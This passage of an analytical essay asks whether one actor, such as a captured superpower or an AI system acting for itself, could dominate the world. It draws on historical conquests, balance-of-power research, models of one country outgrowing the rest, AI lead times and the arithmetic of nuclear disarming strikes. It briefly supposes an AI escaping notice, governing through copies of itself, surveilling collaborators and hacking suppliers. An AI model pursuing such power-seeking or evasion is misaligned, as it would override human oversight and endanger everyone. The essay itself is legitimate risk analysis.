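The Company still lacked secure control of Bengal after putting Mir Jafar on the throne. It deposed him in 1760 for failing to pay what he owed, and the replacement it chose went to war against it. The Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes only in 1765, after winning a much harder battle at Buxar.

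The taxes paid for more Indian soldiers, and with them the Company beat the other Indian powers over the next eighty-odd years. This is the closest historical match to the earlier example of the ten states, in which a strong state defeats nine others separately and absorbs their forces. The Indian rulers could see this happening, and in 1780 Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas, three of the strongest powers in India, formed a coalition against the Company. The Company broke up the coalition by making separate terms with Hyderabad and then with the Marathas. In 1799 Hyderabad's troops helped the Company destroy Mysore. The Company broke Maratha power in 1818 and annexed the Sikh kingdom of Punjab in 1849.

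The East India Company started with a trading post and subdued a subcontinent of independent states that had no common command, so conquest of this kind is possible. But it took 92 years, from the Battle of Plassey to the annexation of Punjab, and the Company had the Royal Navy and the British government behind it. It also always depended on Indian soldiers, and it nearly lost northern India in 1857, when most of its Bengal army mutinied.

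### When states fail to combine

India might have been unlucky, since Europe seems to support Waltz's theory of balancing: nobody has conquered all of it. But Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) that nearly all the evidence for this theory comes from modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it. Because the theory was built to explain Europe, Europe's history can't show that it applies anywhere else.

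Kaufman and colleagues brought together specialists to write eight case studies of other systems of states, including Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after 1492, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The case studies examined whether states under threat joined forces or built up their own strength, and whether power stayed divided or ended up with one state. Waltz had written that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", so history outside Europe was a fair test of his claim. Kaufman and colleagues also compared the results with a larger database covering most of known international history.

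*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports evidence against Waltz's claim. Lasting hegemonies formed routinely in the eight systems, and where no state came to dominate, balancing usually contributed little to that outcome. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and likewise found strong grounds against treating a balance as the normal condition of international politics. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post about the review on the blog Duck of Minerva, he added that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which states still feel pressure to balance but one can't predict from this that a balance will result.

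Ancient China is the most alarming of the eight cases. For more than a century the kingdom of Qin faced six other major states, which repeatedly formed alliances against it. Qin bribed their ministers, offered separate deals and exploited old grudges, and the alliances kept dissolving. Between 230 and 221 BCE Qin conquered all six, one after another. The last, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting while the others fell, and surrendered almost without a battle.

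These findings weaken one objection to the two-step version of the argument, that the rest of the world would unite against a captured superpower. In most of these systems, the other states did not unite, or not for long enough. The findings help the direct version much less. Assyria and Qin were already among the strongest states in their systems when they set out to dominate them. Rome started small, but it grew over centuries by making its defeated neighbours into allies, who supplied half or more of the soldiers in its armies.

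Hegemony also falls short of conquest. Kaufman and colleagues treat hierarchy between states as a matter of degree, running from pure anarchy through hegemony towards empire, and a hegemon may leave its neighbours to run most of their own affairs. Each of these systems also covered only one region. Qin's neighbours had nowhere to retreat to and no distant power to ask for help.

Sometimes an invader loses even when only a minority of the threatened states unite against it. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, most of the several hundred Greek cities stayed neutral or submitted. The cities that fought still won, and the monument they put up at Delphi lists 31 of them.

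The same book suggests a possible reason why nobody balanced against Cortés in time. It counts states as a system only if each has to take the others' behaviour into account when making decisions. Spanish expeditions had reached the Mexican coast only in 1517 and 1518. Moctezuma's envoys met the second, and he had the coast watched afterwards, but Mexican rulers had barely two years to take Spain into account and knew very little about it. Governments today watch each other constantly and have had years of warnings about AI. But an AI system acting for itself would be a new kind of participant, and officials used to watching other states might overlook it.

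### Napoleon and Hitler

Even Europe's record is less comforting than it looks. A coalition eventually defeated Napoleon, but for years his main enemies failed to unite against him. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805, when he beat Austria and Russia, and Austria didn't help Prussia when he crushed it in 1806. In 1812 both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia, and about half of the army he took there was not French. Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain did not all fight him at the same time until 1813, after he had lost most of that army in Russia.

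Hitler's opponents were also slow to act. Britain and France let him take Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland with him, and Italy, Hungary and Romania joined him for a share of the gains. By the time the Soviet Union and the United States were both at war with him, he controlled most of continental Europe. Neither country chose when to enter the war against him, since he invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December.

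Both men did much to create the coalitions that beat them, by attacking a new great power before defeating the last one. A more patient conqueror might have done better. But the coalitions could form late and still win because some strong states were out of the conqueror's reach. Britain was behind the English Channel, most of Russia was too far away to occupy and, in Hitler's case, America was across an ocean. Whether strong states would be out of a new attacker's reach depends on how far and how fast its weapons could travel.

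### How large empires have become

No empire has come close to ruling the whole world. The political scientist Rein Taagepera estimates that the British Empire, the largest by area, covered about 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920, just under a quarter of the earth's land. The Mongols had about 24 million, or 16%. Qing China probably ruled the largest share of the world's people, with around 380 million out of a little over a billion in 1820, or more than a third. The much higher figure of 44% sometimes given for ancient Persia is unreliable because nobody knows the population of the ancient world well enough.

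If conquering one region makes it easier to conquer another, it is puzzling that nobody has ever conquered them all. A reader raised this question in an online discussion of Kokotajlo's essay. Cortés, for example, used his Mexican allies to attack the next set of neighbours almost as soon as Tenochtitlan had fallen.

The number of soldiers needed to keep control probably grows faster than the empire. Suppose each province supplies 10,000 soldiers, and controlling it takes 2,000 soldiers plus another 200 for every province in the empire, since a larger empire has longer distances, more languages and more ambitious governors. An empire with n provinces then has 8n − 0.2n² thousand soldiers to spare for further conquest. It has 60,000 to spare with 10 provinces and 80,000 with 20. After that, each new province adds more to the number of soldiers needed for control than it supplies, so the surplus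 falls to 60,000 with 30 provinces and to zero with 40.

The Mongols may have conquered more than they could hold. Within about half a century of Genghis Khan's first conquests abroad, his grandsons were fighting each other over the succession, and the empire split into four.

The limit in this model comes from the extra 200 soldiers. If the extra were only 100, the peak would come at 40 provinces instead of 20, and the empire would have 160,000 soldiers to spare there instead of 80,000. If it were zero, there would be no limit. An AI system that could read every report at once, and whose governors were copies of itself, might come close to that. But the number of soldiers needed also depends on how willing people are to be ruled. The British Empire had telegraphs, radio and aircraft, and still lost most of its territory in the twenty years after 1947, because its subjects had become much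 less willing to be ruled by foreigners.

### How many guards would the world need?

Military planners' best-known rule of thumb is that controlling a population takes 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the world's 8.2 billion people, that would be 164 million. The world's armed forces have roughly 27 million people on active duty, including paramilitary forces, so a conqueror would need about six times as many.

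The rule goes back to Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, the same analyst who later wrote about how Arab governments protect themselves against coups. His reasoning was that guards have to protect and control the population, so their number should depend on how many people there are and hardly at all on how many guerrillas. He compared past operations, and the ratios varied a great deal:

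| Operation | Security forces per 1,000 people | Same ratio for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 47 million |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| British forces in Malaya (1952) and Northern Ireland | about 20 | 164 million |

Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and only two of them reached 20. The figure became a rule later. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan updated his analysis before the American invasion in 2003 and calculated that stabilising Iraq, with its 25 million people, would take 500,000 foreign troops. The United States sent far fewer, and the insurgency that followed made the number famous.

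The lower rows of the table describe populations in revolt, while the top row describes one that had surrendered. German civilians in 1945 mostly obeyed, and one constable for every 450 of them was enough to keep order. If the whole world surrendered in the same way, 18 million guards might be enough. The world's existing forces would be more than enough if they obeyed the taker.

If they didn't, the taker would have to find the guards elsewhere and keep them in place for years. Human soldiers also need rest and training between tours. Quinlivan calculated that sustaining 10 soldiers per 1,000 people in a city of one million could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, and he concluded that many single countries were already too big for outsiders to stabilise. If a third of an army can be on duty at any time, keeping 164 million guards at their posts takes an army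 of 492 million.

Later research casts doubt on the rule. Jeffrey Friedman, in a 2011 article in *Security Studies*, used data on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. He found that more troops per inhabitant went with somewhat better results, but there was no threshold at 20 per 1,000 or anywhere else, and troop density was a poor predictor of who would win a particular war. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reports that recent studies generally find that manpower helps, but experts still disagree about how much.

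Researchers also disagree about what to count. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes correlated with the ratio of government forces to insurgents, a measure Quinlivan had set aside. Governments with more than ten times as many fighters as the rebels nearly always won. By this measure, the number of guards needed to hold the world depends on how many people rebel. If one person in 1,000 took up arms, there would be 8.2 million rebels, and holding them down would take 82 million guards. If only one in 10,000 did, 8.2 million guards would be enough. The figure of 164 million is therefore best taken as a rough estimate of the guards needed to hold a world that was actively resisting, and the real requirement could be a small fraction of it.

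### Collaborators and robots

Around 1900, the British ruled nearly 300 million people in India with about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers, or less than one soldier per 1,000 people. About a thousand senior officials ran the civil administration, and Indians did nearly all the rest of its work. Gandhi concluded in 1909 that British rule depended on this cooperation, writing, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." Someone who found enough people willing to serve him might be able to hold the world with a similarly small share of its people.

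But collaborators want something in return, and they can stop helping. The British had to share out offices and privileges, let hundreds of princes keep their thrones, and eventually leave. A ruler who depends on local helpers has the same weakness as the dictators in Forethought's report, whose soldiers and officials can desert or strike. This may not be fatal if AI can monitor the helpers, since people who can't talk safely find it hard to organize a strike.

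Robots would not desert or need leave, and they could stay on duty almost all the time, so the rotation problem would mostly go away. The world's factories build roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If a security robot were about as hard to make as a car, they could build the necessary 164 million in less than two years. Cameras and drones might reduce the number needed, since one machine could watch many more people than one soldier can.

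But those factories, and the mines and power stations that supply them, are spread over dozens of countries. Someone who could use them all to build his garrison would already control most of the world's industry. Someone who held a single country would have to build the robots there, with that country's own output, while other countries could see what he was doing. China makes about a third of the world's cars, so even a ruler of China who switched every car plant to making robots would need five or six years at the present rate. He could do it faster only if his economy was growing much faster than everyone else's.

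## Growth models: could a captured leading state outgrow the others?

A ruler whose economy was larger than all the others combined, and growing faster, could far more easily build a garrison for the world. Tom Davidson considers how a country could reach that position in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, his August 2025 essay for Forethought. The essay is the fullest account of how the second step of the two-step version could happen peacefully. The leading country would grow until it produced nearly everything, without invading anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative.

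### When a lead widens by itself

Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. Growth like this is exponential, meaning the rate stays the same however large the economy becomes, so countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of total output. If two blocs produce 60% and 40% of the total, and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one will still produce 60% in a century.

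Davidson thinks growth could become faster than exponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. Today a country can use its output to buy more machines, but not more people to work them. With AGI it could also buy workers, in the form of chips and robots, and their output would pay for more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

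He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t), where Y₀ is a bloc's initial output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. A bloc's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. If k is 0.001, a bloc that produces 60 grows at 6% a year and one that produces 40 grows at 4%.

| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
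| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc gains only 9 percentage points in the first ten years but 12 in the last year and a half. Two months later its output would be infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period before growth reaches some physical limit.

The smaller bloc reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and from then on it follows the larger bloc's path with that same delay. The leader grows more and more during each such interval. Davidson makes the same point with present growth rates. A country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3%. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

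### A quarter of the world against three quarters

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every other country were an isolated economy, the United States would be the largest and would outgrow them all. But countries that trade extensively grow together, so how fast each one grows depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. With the same value of k, if the United States starts at 25 and trades with nobody, and the rest of the world starts at 75, the American share of world output falls to 10% after ten years and about 1% after 13.

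This is why a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others on its own. Davidson doubts that the United States, with a quarter of world output, could bargain for a large enough share, because its own share would shrink if the talks failed.

The other countries would in effect balance against the leader just by continuing to trade with each other. This would be easier than forming a military alliance, because they wouldn't have to send troops or agree on a strategy, and the trade makes each of them richer anyway.

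Davidson suggests that the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in technology. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72% of the total. The same growth would give China two thirds. But the British example is fairly weak support for the idea, because the rise took four centuries and stopped at 8%, and by 1914 Germany and the United States had adopted British methods and overtaken British industry.

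A bloc of the United States and its allies could pass one half much sooner. Davidson's rounded figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. Without Canada, the bloc would have less than half.

### Losing suppliers

The equation treats output as one quantity, but an economy needs chips, roads, robots and much else, and no country makes everything. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. To replace ASML, the United States would have to rediscover much of the company's expertise.

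Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If all countries lost two thirds of their output, the leader would still have more than half of the total and could pull ahead. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get a deal that preserved its lead. He thinks growth might be so fast by then that the leader would make up its losses within weeks.

This reply depends on the losses being similar. If the bloc that produced 60 lost more than a third of its output and the others lost nothing, it would become the smaller bloc and fall behind. Even equal losses would slow the leader. In the example, cutting both blocs' output by two thirds would triple the time the leader needs, because growth depends on size, giving its rivals those extra years to react.

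### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Other states can copy what the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to make its R1 model. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that it performed better with more computing time, and Davidson thinks even this graph made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

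He expects a lot of diffusion by default, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI could design better robots, but American companies would earn the most by selling that skill to places that can build the robots, such as Germany. The robots would then be in Germany, where they would help build the next generation. If several American companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

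To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer. AI companies would resist, and many voters would dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. Davidson thinks a ban is more likely after a coup, whose leaders could override this resistance and might want dominance for its own sake.

But a coup that made the ban easier could also make the bloc smaller. The allies who bring the American bloc to just over half of world output are democracies, and they might not join a trading bloc led by a dictator who was openly trying to outgrow everyone else. Without them, his bloc would have 25% of world output, unless AI had already raised the American share. A country that hoards its technology may also lose access to technology developed elsewhere. In one recent model of AI research, organisations that share improvements can speed each other up indefinitely, even when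 none of them could keep accelerating alone.

Kokotajlo believes that Davidson worries too much about copying. In their online exchange, he argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times faster than normal, a German firm may still need months to understand a new machine, which will be obsolete by then. Leaks should also become rarer once AI systems do the secret work, because no human employees will know the secrets. He thought that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow everyone else with a six-month lead if progress was as fast as in his scenario *AI 2027* and nobody attacked it or imposed an embargo.

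Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, either their own or a foreign company's, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing because the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo, however, had been imagining superhuman AI on one side only. Davidson then granted that if progress was that fast, six months of it might amount to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copiers might well be too slow.

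He still had two doubts. Rapid software progress has to end, and if building up industry takes many more years, the others will have equally good AI for most of that time. Companies like ASML could also refuse to help the leader unless they get a large share of the gains, and wait six months to deal with its rival instead. Kokotajlo thought that a superhuman AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring its staff away.

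Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to build factories and robots after the AI exists. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has built an economy that way.

### Breaking away again

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of world output form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from then doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

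He doesn't find this objection decisive. Members might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do even though others could later follow their example against them. They might share an ideology that no smaller group among them would share, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. If the bloc is one country, its government can also stop half the economy from splitting off. A dictator with loyal machines could probably do this better than an elected government, so the objection is weaker against a captured state than against an alliance.

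### Space, and a company in place of a country

Output can't grow forever, and the other states would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson thinks space could make its lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever controlled the solar system would have vastly more than everyone else. If countries could take these resources only in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output wouldn't increase its share. But if it had temporarily reached 90%, it could take 90% of the resources and keep that share after its rivals caught up in technology. It could gain even more if the first to arrive can take nearly everything, which Davidson considers plausible but doesn't try to settle.

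In an appendix, he asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the chips. It would then have to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

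Davidson estimated that capital would double in about a year just after AGI. At that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that he should start counting after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when doubling might be faster. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thinks it unlikely. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that help its rivals, but the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in as the company gained enough industry to build an army.

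### Would growth speed up at all?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) had already examined whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. The case for it starts from long-run history, in which world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. One explanation is that new ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

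There is also evidence against explosive growth. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years, while ideas have become harder to find. A few tasks that machines can't do might also hold back all the rest. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% until 2100. But the experts weren't asked about advanced AI, or about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, which weakens the survey as evidence. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

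He has since worked with economists on a formal model, published in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In the model, growth explodes if two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one loop, research in one field helps research in others, and in the other, higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, output goes to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. That condition is much less demanding than full automation of the economy, but it comes from a single simulation, which doesn't show which country would get the growth.

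JS Denain and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, argue that predictions of nanotechnology and of vast solar collectors in space often rest only on AI becoming more capable (*The Epoch Brief* newsletter, 2026). They see little serious analysis of how hard such things are to build. This criticism applies to Davidson's argument about space and to Kokotajlo's hopes for very fast industrial growth.

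### How long do leads in AI last?

The argument also depends on the leading country staying ahead. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and a typical model led for about seven weeks.

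This is a bigger problem for the single company in Davidson's appendix than for a captured country. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so a person who controlled the United States would have power over all three, whichever was ahead at the time.

The distance between countries is harder to measure. In mid-2026 Epoch AI's index listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at about 161 and Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about 153. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 in November 2025, six months before Alibaba released its model. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gap equals about seven months. Both estimates of the lag are rough because the uncertainty ranges for the two models' scores overlap slightly.

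Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter even more for diffusion, because a government can't recall them. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they were three months behind the best closed models on average, and it puts the lag since January 2026 at four months. The newest figures in its *Open-weight models* are larger for particular skills, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities (in an October 2026 comparison) and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Another comparison used private questions, which developers can't train on, and suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost half.

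How much a lead of several months is worth depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose that two countries follow the same path and one is always a fixed number of months behind. The leader's share of their combined output would then be:

| Output doubles every | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| 4 months | 67% | 77% | 89% |
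| 1 month | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

None of these leads comes close to dominance with Davidson's estimate of a one-year doubling time, though even a four-month lead might be enough with monthly doubling. The table probably overstates the United States' advantage, because a lead in AI models is not the same as a lead in output, and China already has more of the factories that would have to build the robots.

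The present lags also arose while American companies were publishing some of their methods and selling access to most of their models. A ruler who stopped this might lengthen the lead, but he couldn't take back what others had already learned. In mid-2026, several Chinese companies were developing strong models of their own.

### Does AI research accelerate itself yet?

A lead of a few months could grow if the leader's AI sped up its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out whether this is happening. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. For this to happen, more capable AI has to help researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms have to make the next AI more capable, and each round of improvement has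 to be strong enough to speed up the next.

Whether it does depends on whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is how much algorithms improve as research effort grows, which they put at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capabilities improve as algorithms do, which they estimate at 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index. The third is how much research effort rises with capabilities, which they know least about. It would have to be above about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

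They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Its Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, so progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A wider survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

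But the comparison is quite sensitive to the first number. In one newer estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work rose 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

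AI use in research is growing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. A company would hardly pay that much for useless tools, though spending is not a direct measure of results.

For one country to outgrow the others, though, AI would have to speed up other work as well as AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because a computer can quickly check whether code runs faster, while much other work is harder to judge. So far the broader effects are small. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their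 firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

A narrow acceleration could still give a captured state much better hacking tools or weapons software long before its share of world output changed much. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power between companies or countries. But a ruler who relied on such an advantage would be trying to defeat rivals who still had their own armies and most of the world's factories, so he would no longer be following Davidson's peaceful route.

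## Rival militaries and nuclear weapons: strategic analysis and exercises

The ruler of a captured superpower would have to deal with other states' existing armed forces until his economy had outgrown everyone else's. He could try to destroy those forces or frighten their governments into obeying him. Nuclear weapons make both much harder, but analysts disagree about whether that will still be true when AI is far more capable.

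### Who has the weapons

Governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The United States spent $954 billion, China about $336 billion and Russia about $190 billion. Whoever seized the United States would therefore start out facing states that together spend about twice as much on their militaries. SIPRI also reports that American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, while spending in the rest of the world grew by 9.2%.

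Fifteen states account for 80% of the world's military spending. This helps a would-be conqueror, because most of the other 185 or so couldn't resist much on their own.

Nuclear weapons are even more concentrated. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. It counts a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces.

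| State | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

Estimates of how many warheads China and India have deployed are very uncertain. Still, a person who seized the United States would face about 6,000 warheads in eight other states, and Russia's arsenal alone is larger than the American one.

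Some of those warheads belong to American allies, who have begun to prepare for an America they can't rely on. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and that December British officials watched a French nuclear exercise for the first time. Kristensen and Korda attribute this partly to the words and actions of the second Trump administration. If allies hedge this much against an elected president, they would presumably hedge more against someone who had just overthrown the constitution. Britain would have a particular problem because it depends on the United States to service the American-built missiles on its submarines.

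### Hitting back after losing

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described it as the basis of nuclear deterrence. A state with this capability can make attacking it suicidal, even for a much stronger state. The United States gets it from silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

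A president has no comparable protection against a coup, because the plotters are taking over the army that might avenge him. Loyal battalions can fight on for a while, but they would be wrecking their own country, and in Singh's account most change sides once they expect to lose. A submarine crew whose country has just been destroyed, by contrast, has no winning side to join.

Nuclear powers have also planned for the loss of their leaders, which is what plotters try to bring about. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate. He opens it if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the national leadership.

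By Qi's rule, coup plotters need a 75% chance of success if failure would be three times as bad as success would be good. If failure means losing several of the attacker's largest cities, it might be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and he would need at least a 99% chance of success.

### Two hundred warheads

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, slightly more than India has. An attacker has to destroy each one separately before the rival can use it, and each attempt succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that no warhead survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive.

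The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.65% per attempt to have an even chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure, it would need 99.995%, or one failure in 20,000 attempts.

The attacker could make two attempts on every warhead. If the second attempts were independent of the first, the chance that none survived would rise to 98%. But if he missed a warhead because he had the wrong location, he would probably miss it again.

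Warheads are also grouped together. If the 200 were on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, his chance of destroying them all would be about 90%. An average of two warheads would still survive, because any submarine that escaped would have 20 on board. Real submarines can carry many more. Winter-Levy mentions a maximum of about 200, and Kristensen and Korda's estimates imply that an American submarine normally carries 80 to 100.

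China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea keep most or all of their warheads in storage, so a surprise attack on one of them might have to hit far fewer targets than the country has warheads. But in a crisis they would have time to spread their weapons out.

A shared weakness could make the attacker's task much easier. Suppose there is an even chance that he has found a flaw that blocks every launch order, and that otherwise he must rely on the 200 separate attempts. His chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 13% to 57%. As with the nine simultaneous coups, one common cause can matter more than any improvement in the separate attempts. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, although experts assume that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and has no part in launch decisions.

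The attacker's own errors can have a common cause too. If there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled his whole intelligence system, his chance of complete success can't exceed 95%, however accurate his weapons are.

Missile defence helps by stopping some of the warheads that the attacker failed to destroy. The table assumes that the rival launches every surviving warhead and that each interception is independent.

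| Chance of destroying each warhead before launch | No defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 13% |
| 99% | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

*Chance that none of 200 warheads reaches its target*

A defence that stops 90% of warheads would still let through about 20 of a full salvo of 200, which would be a catastrophe. If a first strike left a rival with only about two warheads, the same defence would usually stop them both. A rival may therefore feel threatened by a defence that couldn't prevent a catastrophe in an all-out attack.

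Someone trying to rule the world would have to disarm all eight of the other nuclear powers. If he had an 82% chance of disarming each one, and the outcomes were independent, his chance of disarming all eight would be about 20%. He would also have to attack them almost simultaneously, since any government that watched him disarm another would put its own forces on alert.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

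People worried that a first strike could disarm a nuclear power before they worried about AI. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that better accuracy and sensors were making it harder for any country to protect its arsenal by hardening or hiding it. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.

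Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make it possible to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any remaining missiles, and overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that none of this is physically impossible and that the main obstacle has been cost. A country whose AI did most of its engineering could build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors far more cheaply than a rival could build missiles and submarines. More accurate weapons could also be less powerful, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which leaders might find easier to contemplate.

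In his partly illustrative figures, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, matching his figure for the missile. His example of the defence winning uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut.

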